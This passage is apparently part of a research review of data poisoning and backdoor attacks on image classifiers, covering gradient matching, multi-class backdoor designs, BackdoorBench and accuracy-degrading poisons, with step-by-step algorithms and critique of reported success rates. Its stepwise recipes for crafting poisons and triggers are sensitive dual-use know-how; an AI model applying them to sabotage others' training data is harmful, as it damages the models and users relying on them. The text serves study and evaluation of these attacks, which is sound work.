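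Another experiment spread the poisons evenly over all ten classes, again with a total share of 10%, and tried each of the nine adversarial labels for birds. The victims gave the chosen label 40–50% of the time on average. So the poisons don't have to come from the class that the attacker wants the victim to predict, which matters when each class is a tiny part of the dataset.

### Gradient matching

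Geiping and colleagues found a way to influence training without simulating it. They alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the attacked image with the wrong label.

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss for the attacked image with the adversarial label, and *h* the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their own, correct labels. Both are lists with one number for each weight in the network. The alignment loss is

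> B = 1 − (*g* · *h*) / (‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*‖),

where *g* · *h* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. B is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. With only two weights, *g* = (3, 4) and *h* = (4, 3) would give B = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Multiplying *h* by ten would leave B unchanged, since only the direction counts.

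Geiping and colleagues ignore the size of the gradients because it varies greatly during training. On CIFAR-10, replacing B with the ordinary distance between the gradients cut the success rate from 91% to 61%, although the distance worked better than B on very narrow networks.

The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data, keep its weights fixed and compute *g*.
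2. Choose the base images from the training images that carry the adversarial label.
3. Add a small random change to each base image, within the perturbation bound.
4. Randomly shift, crop and sometimes flip the altered images, as the victim's training program is likely to do.
5. Compute *h* and B, and work out how B depends on each pixel.
6. Adjust the pixels to lower B, and trim any change that exceeds the bound. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been 250 adjustments.
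7. Go back to step 3 with new random changes, for eight starts in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

Neither *g* nor *h* involves the clean training images, so the program processes only the attacked image and the poisons. The weights also stay fixed, so one pretrained network is enough. MetaPoison, by contrast, must run its training steps on clean and poisoned images together and keep 24 networks in training.

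Poisons made with a single network could still work only on that network, and step 4 does much to prevent this. Without step 4, the attack succeeded every time against victims that trained on unaltered copies of the images, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that flipped and cropped them. Adding step 4 raised the success rate against victims that flipped and cropped the images to 91.25%.

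Geiping and colleagues also argue mathematically that if the gradient of the victim's training loss stays well within 90 degrees of *g*, and the training steps are small enough, each step lowers the loss for the adversarial label. But the algorithm aligns the gradients at only one setting of the weights, and the victim passes through many others during training. The argument also shows only that the loss for the adversarial label will level off, which could happen before the victim predicts that label. A measurement on a ResNet-18 is better evidence. The alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and turned negative in training on clean data.

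### The methods compared on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on victim models trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned images. They put the objectives of feature collision and bullseye polytope into their own program, so these attacks also used one network and random flips and crops. For MetaPoison, they ran the original code. Each figure is an average over ten attacked images, with eight victim models for each image.

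| Attack | Six-layer network, bound 32/255 | ResNet-18, bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% (bound 16/255) | 42.50% |

On ResNet-18, the attacks designed for fixed features almost always failed, as expected. They often worked on the small network, so the claim that feature collision cannot succeed against a network trained from scratch is too strong. The bound of 32/255 was unusually large, however. On the small network, the gap between gradient matching and bullseye polytope was 7.5 percentage points, which is too small to rely on given standard errors of about 9 and 8 points.

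MetaPoison did worse here than in its own paper. Geiping was a lead author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. But he and his colleagues acknowledge that its settings suited a bound of 8/255 with a colour shift, which they didn't use here. In the small-network test, they report MetaPoison's result at 16/255 because it did worse at 32/255. Gradient matching is also less successful under the standard conditions of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which include a tighter bound.

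The success rate also falls when the attacker attacks several unrelated images at once. With the same 500 poisons, Geiping and colleagues succeeded 90% of the time with one attacked image, 65% with two and 36% with four. With 2,000 poisons and 16 attacked images, they succeeded 18% of the time per image.

### Computing cost

Huang and colleagues report that making 500 MetaPoison poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). They count 5,760 forward and backward passes through a network for each poison, compared with 12,000 for feature collision. This count understates the computation MetaPoison needs, because it leaves out the clean images that MetaPoison also has to process. When poisons make up 1% of the dataset, there are 99 clean images for every poison.

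Geiping and colleagues measure MetaPoison's computation in epochs of ordinary training. In each round, MetaPoison goes through the data three times per network, twice for the simulated steps and once for the clean update. Geiping and colleagues double this to allow for working backwards through the steps, then multiply by 60 rounds and 24 networks to get 8,640 epochs. They add 253 epochs for preparing the networks, which makes the total 8,893. The preparation figure should be 276 (0 + 1 + … + 23), but the mistake changes the total by less than 0.3%. The two papers' figures are compatible if an epoch took about 2.4 seconds, which is possible for the small network that Huang and colleagues used.

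Gradient matching takes far less computation by comparison. Eight starts of 250 adjustments to 500 poisons add up to a million image passes, as many as in 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each pass takes more computation than an ordinary one, because the program has to work out how the gradient itself depends on the pixels, and the attacker also needs one trained network.

For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU days to make poisons for a ResNet-18, and say that gradient matching needs less than four GPU hours, at least 3,000 times less. They did not run MetaPoison on ImageNet, but extrapolated its time from the epoch count. The time for gradient matching is low partly because anyone can download a network already trained on ImageNet.

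### ImageNet and a commercial training service

Because the attack needed little computation, Geiping and colleagues could poison the full ImageNet dataset and train victim models on it from scratch. They tested ten random cases, such as making the victim label an otter as *Labrador retriever* or a burrito as *plunger*. When they poisoned 0.05% of the dataset and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 0.05% of the images is half of one class.

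The ImageNet test used only one victim model per case, compared with eight on CIFAR-10, because training on ImageNet takes so much compute. The 80% success rate therefore comes from eight successes in ten training runs, and one different outcome would have changed it by ten percentage points. The result shows that the attack can work on a dataset this large, but gives only a rough idea of how often. The attack also worked against other common architectures.

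Five further ImageNet runs tested what happens when the victim collects only some of the attacker's images. All five attacks succeeded when the researchers randomly removed half of the victim's training data, clean and poisoned alike, and three succeeded when they removed 70%. In a harder version, where the attacker's own network had also learned from only part of the data, four attacks succeeded with half removed and three with 70% removed. The attacker evidently doesn't need to know exactly what the victim trains on.

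Both groups also tested their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing its architecture or training method. For a single case, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 32/255, and had the service train five classifiers. One predicted the adversarial label, a success rate of 20% under their usual rule, and all five ranked that label among their top five predictions. Huang and colleagues had earlier used the service to train 20 classifiers on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, attacking images of ten birds. Their success rate exceeded 15% when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. These attacks can therefore work when the attacker doesn't know the classifier's architecture or training method, though most attempts failed.

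### Use of these attacks in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues (2025, last revised September 2026) evaluate only existing attacks. They use gradient matching and bullseye polytope on victim models trained from scratch, and feature collision and bullseye polytope for transfer learning. Their main dataset is CIFAR-10, and they run additional tests on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Xu and colleagues test transfer learning by taking a network trained on CIFAR-100, freezing it and training a new last layer on 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class. This is closer to normal practice than the test by Zhu and colleagues, who used the same ten classes at both stages of training.

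They also tested gradient matching on a much larger scale than the original paper did. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images with each of the nine possible adversarial labels, for 900 attacks in all, and trained eight victim models for each attack. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, the average success rate was 78.94%. The original paper's 90% came from only ten attacks, though those covered several true classes rather than just airplanes.

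## How are backdoor attacks tested across many classes?

A backdoor attacker poisons the training set once and can then cause errors in any number of images by adding the trigger, whereas an attack on a single test image needs new poisons for each image. With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose which classes' images the trigger should affect and which label the classifier should give them.

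### Four designs

| Design | Images that should respond to the trigger | Label the attacker wants | Number of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Those of one class | One fixed label | 1 |
| All-to-one (or many-to-one) | Those of every class except the adversarial label | One fixed label | 1 |
| All-to-all | Those of every class | The next class in the list | 1 |
| Universal (or many-to-many) | Those of every class | Any label, chosen at test time | One per label |

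In an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, the attacker wants the model to classify a triggered 0 as a 1, a triggered 1 as a 2, and so on, with a triggered 9 classified as a 0. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, lists this design as a variant of BadNets. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) presents the universal design, which was developed for attackers who can poison the data but cannot control training.

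The attack designs differ in what the victim model must learn. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger alone determines the label, so the model can ignore the rest of the image. In an all-to-all attack, the same trigger should produce a different label for each class, so the model still has to recognise the object. A strict one-to-one attack also requires the model to combine the trigger with the object, since a mark that causes stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs should not affect how other signs are classified.

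### Which images count

For a one-to-one attack, the success rate is the share of triggered images from the chosen class that the model gives the adversarial label. The experimenter also tests triggered images from other classes to see whether the backdoor affects them. For an all-to-one attack, the experimenter puts the trigger on test images from every class except the one with the adversarial label. For an all-to-all attack, the experimenter checks whether the model assigns each triggered image to the class that follows its true class.

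A universal attack has a separate success rate for each label. Schneider and colleagues take the average over all *K* labels:

> ASR = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASR_K) / *K*,

where ASR₁ is the success rate when the attacker wants the first label, and so on. One victim is enough to test every label. On ImageNet, trying all 1,000 triggers on all 50,000 validation images would take 50 million predictions but only one training run. The attacks on single images, by contrast, needed at least one new network for each case.

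Truong and colleagues leave images of the adversarial label out of their test set to measure how well the attacker can change predictions. If the adversarial label is *truck* and the victim model classifies a triggered image of a truck as a truck, that is no evidence of a backdoor. Counting such images can make a useless attack look partly successful. For an unpoisoned ten-class classifier with 95% accuracy and evenly spread errors, including the trucks raises the measured attack success rate from about 0.6% to 10%. With 1,000 classes, including images of the adversarial label adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

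If every test image counts toward every label's score, a classifier that ignores the triggers scores 1/*K* on average over the *K* labels. This baseline doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier gives each image exactly one label whether or not that label is correct.

### How the trigger gets into the training data

Most of the experiments below plant the trigger as *BadNets* did, by adding it to training images and changing their labels. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the adversarial label. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains why clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned images. A truck image with the trigger still shows wheels and a cab, so the model can learn to label it *truck* without using the trigger. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to a bird image and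 labels it *truck*, only the trigger links the image to its label.

Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack keeps the trigger out of the training data. It uses feature collision to make ordinary-looking images with the adversarial label match the features of triggered images from another class. Schwarzschild and colleagues later tested clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors under the same conditions.

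### One attack, many success rates

Truong and colleagues (2020) varied the trigger, the architecture and the adversarial label while keeping the rest of the test the same. They used CIFAR-10 and Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. They tested transfer learning, with all three networks starting from weights trained on ImageNet.

Each dataset was split into three parts. The largest, 76% of the images, included the poisons and was used to train the victim model. Another 19% was kept clean for later retraining, and the remaining 5% became the triggered test set. For Flowers, that 5% is only about 210 images, or roughly 170 excluding those with the adversarial label.

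The researchers made each poisoned image by copying an image from another class and adding the trigger, then used the copy to replace an image with the adversarial label. The original stayed in its own class, so no class changed size. They replaced 10% of the images with the adversarial label, which was 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and between 1.7% and 2.5% of the Flowers training set, depending on the label.

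The strength of the trigger depends on a number α between 0 and 1. Where the trigger covers a pixel, the new value is

> (1 − α) × original value + α × trigger value.

At α = 1 the trigger completely hides the original. Truong and colleagues used this setting for two triggers, a black square in a fixed position and a black square placed at random. The other two triggers covered the whole image. One was a pattern of vertical waves at α = 0.1. The other, called low-variance, used α = 0.5 and came from patterns that account for very little of the variation among the training images. The researchers chose 0.1 and 0.5 as the strongest values that did not make the alteration completely obvious.

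The table gives the success rates of the all-to-one attack.

| Dataset and trigger | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, fixed square | 75% | 65% | 33% |
| Flowers, random square | 64% | 58% | 15% |
| Flowers, waves | 24% | 18% | 14% |
| Flowers, low-variance | 26% | 6% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed square | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, random square | 61% | 53% | 43% |
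| CIFAR-10, waves | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, low-variance | 55% | 6% | 16% |

The success rates range from 6% to 90%. The waves were the most successful trigger against two of the three networks on CIFAR-10 but did badly on Flowers. An experimenter who tried only one trigger could therefore have reported a very high or a very low rate, depending on the trigger and dataset.

Each Flowers average also comes from only five networks, and each CIFAR-10 average from only ten. The experiment consisted of 180 training runs, one for each combination of trigger, architecture and adversarial label. The architectures also differed in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where ResNet-50 reached only 69–74% and NasNet about 93%. The 90% success rate was therefore measured on a weak classifier, and the difference between the two networks may be due as much to training as to design.

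In a smaller test with NasNet and the label *truck*, the waves were already very effective at a class share of 2%, which is 0.2% of CIFAR-10. The random square needed impractically large shares to reach even a moderate success rate. Another test shows how a trigger can distort the measured success rate. When a trigger covers the whole image at α = 1, all triggered test images are identical, so the victim must give them the same label and the success rate can only be 0% or 100%.

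### One source class or many

Truong and colleagues also compared one-to-one with all-to-one attacks, using the same number of poisons. The one-to-one attack did worse in all six combinations of dataset and architecture, by 18 to 46 percentage points. With NasNet on CIFAR-10, for instance, it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 73% for all-to-one. They suggest that a victim model learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of object that share a label.

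That explanation is plausible, but Truong and colleagues don't say whether they tested the one-to-one victims on the source class alone or on all the classes except the adversarial label. If they used all of them, the lower rate may partly mean that the backdoor stayed confined to the source class, which would be a success for a one-to-one attacker.

The adversarial label mattered too. *Rose* was the hardest label to attack on Flowers and *truck* the hardest on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained ten ResNet-50s for each of the five flower labels, with the fixed square as the trigger. The label had little effect on clean accuracy but a large effect on the attack's success rate, which averaged 82% over these 50 networks, compared with 75% for the five networks in the main experiment.

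### An attacker who supplies one class

In all these tests, the attacker could take images from any class. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the images for a single class and never sees the rest, such as a botanist who contributes photographs of a local plant or a person who submits pictures of their own face. This attacker has to use a clean-label backdoor, because relabelled images of other objects would stand out in a collection meant to show only one thing.

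Nguyen and colleagues improve the attack by choosing which images get the trigger. They look for images that are unlike the rest of their class, because the victim will find these hard to learn from their ordinary features and will rely more on the trigger. The selection takes three steps:

1. Run every image of the class through a network already trained on other data, to get its features.
2. For each image, find the 50 images of the class with the most similar features and calculate the average distance to them. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their features.
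3. Add the trigger to the images with the largest average distances.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the class poisoned and a ResNet-18 as the victim, the new selection method raised the success rate of a BadNets-style checkerboard trigger from 45% to about 92%. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes, the same trigger succeeded only 6% of the time with random selection and 8–11% with the new method. SIG, a faint wave pattern, did much better on GTSRB. On photographs of 50 public figures, SIG succeeded 13% of the time with random selection and 25% with the new method, although the attacker had poisoned 20% of one person's pictures.

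The attacker doesn't need access to the whole class. An attacker who could access only 20% of one CIFAR-10 class and poisoned 5% of the class reached a success rate of 69% by carefully selecting which images to poison, compared with 76% for an attacker who could choose from the whole class.

The GTSRB classes vary widely in size, so Nguyen and colleagues could test how much the choice of class matters. They attacked four classes, one at a time, and poisoned 10% of each with the wave pattern.

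| Images in the class | Poisons | Success, random selection | Success, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

With random selection, the same attack on the same dataset looks either fairly dangerous or almost harmless, depending on the class. Class size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the attack did worst on the class of 300 images and ten times better on a class half as large. The test includes only one class of each size, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the sign itself. When the poisoned share of the class is fixed, smaller classes also get fewer poisons, and 15 poisons are less than 0.04% of the dataset.

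Nguyen and colleagues' main GTSRB results all come from one of the largest classes, which has 1,500 images. An average over all 43 classes could have been much lower.

### A trigger for every label

A universal attacker wants to choose any target label after training. Running a separate backdoor attack for each label takes too many poisons. Schneider and colleagues say such attacks usually need hundreds of poisons per label, which would be more than 10% of the dataset on ImageNet. Their method needs only a few per label because it gives similar classes similar triggers, so poisons for one label also help the victim model learn the triggers for others.

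The attacker first turns each class into a code of 30 binary digits:

1. Take 25 images from each class and run them through a publicly available network to get their features.
2. Reduce the features of each image to 30 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the combinations of features that best separate the classes.
3. Average these numbers over the images of each class, then average the class averages to find a common centre.
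4. Compare each class with the centre. Wherever its number is higher, write 1, and otherwise write 0.

The attacker then makes the poisons:

5. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares, each 8 × 8 pixels. This is the trigger for that label.
6. Pick a random training image, stamp the grid in its top left corner and change its label to the one that the code represents. Do this equally often for every label.

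The grid covers 3.8% of the image. In another version, the attacker blends a faint pattern of coloured rectangles over the whole image. To make the trained model predict a particular label, the attacker adds the code for that label to any image.

Poisons for one class also help the victim learn the triggers for other classes. In an invented example with six-digit codes, *spaniel* is 110100, *terrier* is 110101 and *lorry* is 001011. The triggers for *spaniel* and *terrier* differ in only one square, so a poison for *spaniel* also teaches the victim most of the trigger for *terrier*. The triggers for *spaniel* and *lorry* differ in every square, but a poison for one still helps somewhat with the other because each square has the same meaning across all 1,000 classes.

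For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each label an unrelated random pattern of the same size. They trained ResNet-18 victims from scratch on ImageNet.

| Poisons per label | Dataset share | Grid, shared code | Grid, random | Blend, shared code | Blend, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

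A classifier that ignored the triggers would also score 0.1%, if every test image counted, so the random patterns had no effect in most of these tests. With eight poisons per label, however, the random grids beat the shared code. Thirty digits are too few to give every class its own code, and when two classes have the same one, the attacker can't choose between them. Schneider and colleagues also found that the victim model learned the shared code gradually from the start, but learned the random grids only after about 70 epochs, once it had begun to overfit. Stopping the training earlier would have prevented the random-grid backdoor.

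Success rates varied widely between labels, so an attacker who cares about one particular label can't rely on the average. With two poisons per label, the median success rate was 98% and the mean was about 80%, but at least one label had a rate of zero. With five poisons per label, at least one label still had a rate of zero.

The attacker also had an advantage in the ImageNet test because the network that supplied the features had the same architecture (ResNet-18) and training data (ImageNet) as the victim.

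### Poisons for some labels help with others

Schneider and colleagues tested directly whether poisoning some classes makes attacks on other classes more successful. They gave each of 100 ImageNet classes exactly one poison and spread a growing number of poisons over the other 900. As that number grew, the success rate on the 100 classes rose from negligible to over 70%, even though each still had only one poison. With random patterns, the success rate didn't rise.

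The attacker did not need all 900 classes. In a second test, the researchers kept the total at 4,600 poisons but concentrated the additional ones on fewer labels.

| Other labels that received poisons | Poisons for each of them | Success on the 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.77% |
| 600 | 7.5 on average | 70.45% |
| 300 | 15 | 71.78% |
| 100 | 45 | 67.72% |

An attacker who can poison one tenth of the labels heavily can therefore attack another tenth with a single poison each. Inspecting only the images in a few sensitive classes gives little protection, because each of those classes may contain just one poison. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a label has no poison, since each of the 100 labels had at least one.

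The attack also worked on datasets with more classes than ImageNet-1K, but its success rate fell as the number of classes grew. Schneider and colleagues took the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes from the full ImageNet collection and used 12,000 poisons each time. The success rate was 99.73% with 2,000 classes, 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. Because the total was fixed, the number of poisons per label fell from six to three and then to two, and the poisoned share of the dataset fell from 0.40% to 0.15%. The decline could come from the additional classes, the lower rate of poisoning or both. Random patterns did slightly better than the shared code with 2,000 classes but failed completely with 4,000 and 6,000.

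### An imperceptible version

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the black and white grid, which is easy to see, with faint noise over the whole image. It starts from the same kind of code, now with 50 digits, and connects any two classes whose codes differ in fewer than five places. The connection is stronger when the codes are more similar. A graph convolutional network, which passes information between connected classes, then generates one noise pattern per class, so that related classes get related patterns.

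The training of this generator has two goals. An ordinary classifier, already trained on clean ImageNet images, should give each patterned image the attacker's label, and the noise should stay faint. Lin and colleagues measure faintness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 255 is

> PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / *r*),

where *r* is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Their usual minimum of 30 decibels corresponds to an *r* of about 8. The blended pattern of Schneider and colleagues has a PSNR of about 19, or an *r* of about 28.

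Lin and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 72.0% when 0.16% of the dataset was poisoned, or two poisons per label, and 91.3% when the share was 0.62%. In their abstract, they claim success rates of up to 91.3% at shares as low as 0.16%, but their detailed results don't support that combination. They compare the 72.0% with the blended pattern's success rate at the same share, which was far lower at 0.4%. The 72.0% is below the 80.1% that Schneider and colleagues report for the visible grid, so making the trigger invisible still seems to lower the success rate.

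When Lin and colleagues removed all the connections between classes, the success rate at a share of 0.62% fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. Connecting too many classes also reduced it, to 77.6%. As with the visible grid, success varied between labels. The rate was at least 95% for 643 of the 1,000 labels and below 50% for 45.

A noise pattern that fools a clean classifier might also fool the victim without any poisoning, as an evasion attack would. Lin and colleagues don't report how often their patterns work on a victim trained only on clean data, so it isn't clear how much of the success rate comes from the backdoor. Poisoning does contribute, since more poisons raised the success rate. The patterns, made with a ResNet-18, also worked against a ResNet-50. Against a vision transformer, a different type of network, they succeeded 5.1% of the time at a poisoning share of 0.16% and 75.4% at 0.62%.

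The method did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, even though poisoning 0.16% of the dataset gives each label eight poisons on CIFAR-10 and only two on ImageNet. At that share, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 23.3%, compared with 10% for a classifier that ignored the triggers. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the small number of classes, which leaves each label with few others to reinforce its trigger. This explanation fits the design of the attack, but they didn't test it separately. The two datasets also differ in image size, so a test on a 10-class subset of ImageNet would have been more convincing.

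### BackdoorBench

Studies that use different triggers, datasets and numbers of poisoned images are hard to compare, so Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to let researchers run many methods with the same code. Its July 2024 version includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main evaluation covers 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences on four datasets and four architectures, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset poisoned.

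Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 of 15,360 attack and defence pairs, or about three quarters. Some of the missing pairs cannot be tested because a single class of CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet is too small for a clean-label attack to poison 5% or 10% of the dataset.

The four datasets have 10, 43, 100 and 200 classes, so the benchmark is one of the few that can be used to look for an effect of class count. Wu and colleagues measure how well a defence repairs a victim using *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered images that the victim assigns to their true class. If images of the adversarial label are left out, robust accuracy, the attack success rate and the share of images assigned to a third class add up to 100%. With two classes there is no third class, so a defence that stops the attack also restores the right answer.

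In tests on an 18-layer residual network with 5% of the dataset poisoned, the missing share after defence increased with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Wu and colleagues conclude that more classes make it harder to recover the correct label.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy of the clean network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.65% |
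| GTSRB | 43 | 98.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.97% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 57.81% |

Differences in clean accuracy could explain part of this order, but not all of it. A network that gets only 58% of ordinary TinyImageNet pictures right will probably not do better on triggered ones, even after a perfect defence. But the network recovered fewer correct labels on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even though its clean accuracy was higher on GTSRB. With four datasets that differ in many other ways, the effect of the number of classes remains uncertain.

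The fixed dataset shares further complicate the comparison because poisons make up a much larger share of the images with the adversarial label in datasets with more classes. At 5%, an all-to-one attacker who relabels images from other classes adds 2,500 poisons to the 5,000 genuine images of a CIFAR-10 class, so about 33% of the images with that label are poisons. The same dataset share adds 2,500 poisons to 500 genuine images on CIFAR-100 (about 83%) and 5,000 to 500 on TinyImageNet (about 91%).

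BackdoorBench also compared ways of choosing which images to poison, without defences, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At a poisoning share of 1%, choosing the images that a clean network was least confident about generally worked less well than choosing at random. But Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing hard images helped clean-label attacks a great deal. The two results are compatible because the attacks in the BackdoorBench test change the labels. Every poison taken from another class is therefore already unlike the genuine images of the adversarial label, so choosing unusual ones adds little.

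In another test, Wu and colleagues moved the BadNets trigger to a different part of the image after training. On CIFAR-10, a victim model trained with the trigger in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not at the bottom. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but ten times as many classes.

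## How are attacks on overall accuracy tested?

An attack on overall accuracy is usually error-generic, so the attacker doesn't have to choose an attacked image, a trigger or an adversarial label.

Researchers test attacks on overall accuracy in two ways. In one, the attacker adds a small proportion of poisoned images, often 3%, to a clean dataset, which typically lowers a deep network's accuracy by a few percentage points. In the other, the attacker alters every training image, which can make a classifier less accurate than random guessing.

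The names make it easy to confuse attacks that add a few poisoned images with attacks that alter every image. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats "availability poisoning" and "indiscriminate data poisoning" as the same thing, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists five names for the second kind of attack, including "unlearnable examples" and "delusive attacks". An attacker who adds a few poisoned images is usually an outsider trying to sabotage a model, while one who alters every image usually owns the images, like a social media company that wants to display its users' photographs but stop other people from training on them.

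### Adding a few poisons to clean data

The back-gradient attack was slow and barely harmed convolutional networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper by Lu, Kamath and Yu, introduced a faster and stronger alternative, the total-gradient attack. It has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the victim on clean data and record its test accuracy. Also train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce the images it receives.
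2. Pass some of the training images through the autoencoder, together with their labels. The images that come out are the poisons, and they keep their original labels.
3. Adjust the autoencoder so that its poisons raise the substitute's loss on a validation set, then let the substitute train for 20 steps on the clean images and the new poisons. Repeat for 200 epochs.
4. Train a new network from random weights on the clean images and the final poisons, and subtract its test accuracy from the clean network's.

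Step 3 uses the total gradient of the validation loss L with respect to the poisons *P*. In the notation of the earlier optimisation problem, it is

> −(∂²J/∂*P*∂*w*) (∂²J/∂*w*²)⁻¹ (∂L/∂*w*).

From right to left, the three factors describe how the validation loss depends on the weights, how the weights respond to a change in the training objective, and how strongly the poisons change that objective. The middle factor involves a matrix of second derivatives that has too many entries to write out for a large network. The program uses the conjugate gradient method to find the product of the last two factors without storing this matrix. Because a single autoencoder makes all the poisons, the running time doesn't grow with their number.

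In step 4, the new network must train in the same way as the clean one, because a network that trained for fewer epochs would be less accurate anyway and the experimenter would blame the poisons. Retraining also rules out damage that no dataset could cause. In one test, directly overwriting the weights of an MNIST network lowered its accuracy by 86 points, but an attacker who controls only some of the training data may have no way to produce those weights.

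With 3% poisons, the total-gradient attack took 1.1 hours against logistic regression on MNIST, 15 hours against a three-layer network and 75 hours against a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, attacking a ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight GPUs. Lu, Kamath and Yu considered ImageNet still too computationally demanding.

### Gradient cancelling

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first chose the weights they wanted the victim model to end up with. They took a clean network and changed its weights directly until it classified badly, then looked for poisons that would make training stop at those weights.

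Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero. Let *G*(*T*) be the average gradient over the clean images at the bad weights, *G*(*P*) the average over the poisons, and *s* the number of poisons divided by the number of clean images. The attacker minimises

> ½ ‖*G*(*T*) + *s* × *G*(*P*)‖².

If the gradients from the poisons exactly cancel those from the clean images at the bad weights, gradient descent doesn't move away from those weights. For some bad weights, no set of poisons below a certain size can achieve this. Even exact cancellation doesn't guarantee that a victim model trained from random weights will reach the bad weights, so the researchers again retrained before measuring accuracy.

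The table gives the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and victim | Clean accuracy | Total gradient, 3% | Cancelling, 3% | Cancelling, 10% | Cancelling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
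| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

The percentages are relative to the clean dataset, so 100% means one poison for every clean image, or half of the enlarged training set. The poisons start as a random sample of all the training images, so they are spread over every class. The poisoned share of each class therefore stays close to the poisoned share of the whole dataset, however many classes there are.

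Gradient cancelling did far more damage than the earlier attack, but the MNIST figures are probably too high for a realistic attacker. The attack could give the poisons pixel values outside the clean images' range. MNIST images already run from black to white, so an ordinary image file could not store those values. When Lu and colleagues trimmed the poisons back to the normal range, the convolutional network's accuracy drop at 3% shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Sever, a defence that discards the training images with the most unusual gradients, reduced it further to 4.36. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture and had all of its clean training data. The researchers ran the attack for 1,000 epochs in every experiment but do not report running times in hours.

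### Altering every image

When the attacker controls the whole dataset, the victim's training set contains none of the clean images *T*, so training minimises J(*P*, *w*) instead of J(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*). This makes the attacker's task much easier. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) took a network already trained on clean data, kept its weights fixed, and altered each training image over 250 steps to raise that network's loss, as in an evasion attack. They did not simulate the victim's training. Each image kept its correct label, and the perturbation bound was 8/255.

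A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% for a network trained on clean images and 10% for random guessing. Four other architectures scored between 6% and 11%, although the attacker had used only a ResNet-18. Random noise with the same bound lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the direction of the changes matters far more than their size.

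An older method, error-minimising noise, instead alters each image to lower the loss, so that the noise predicts the label and the victim learns the noise rather than the object. In the same comparison, it left the victim at 19.85% accuracy.

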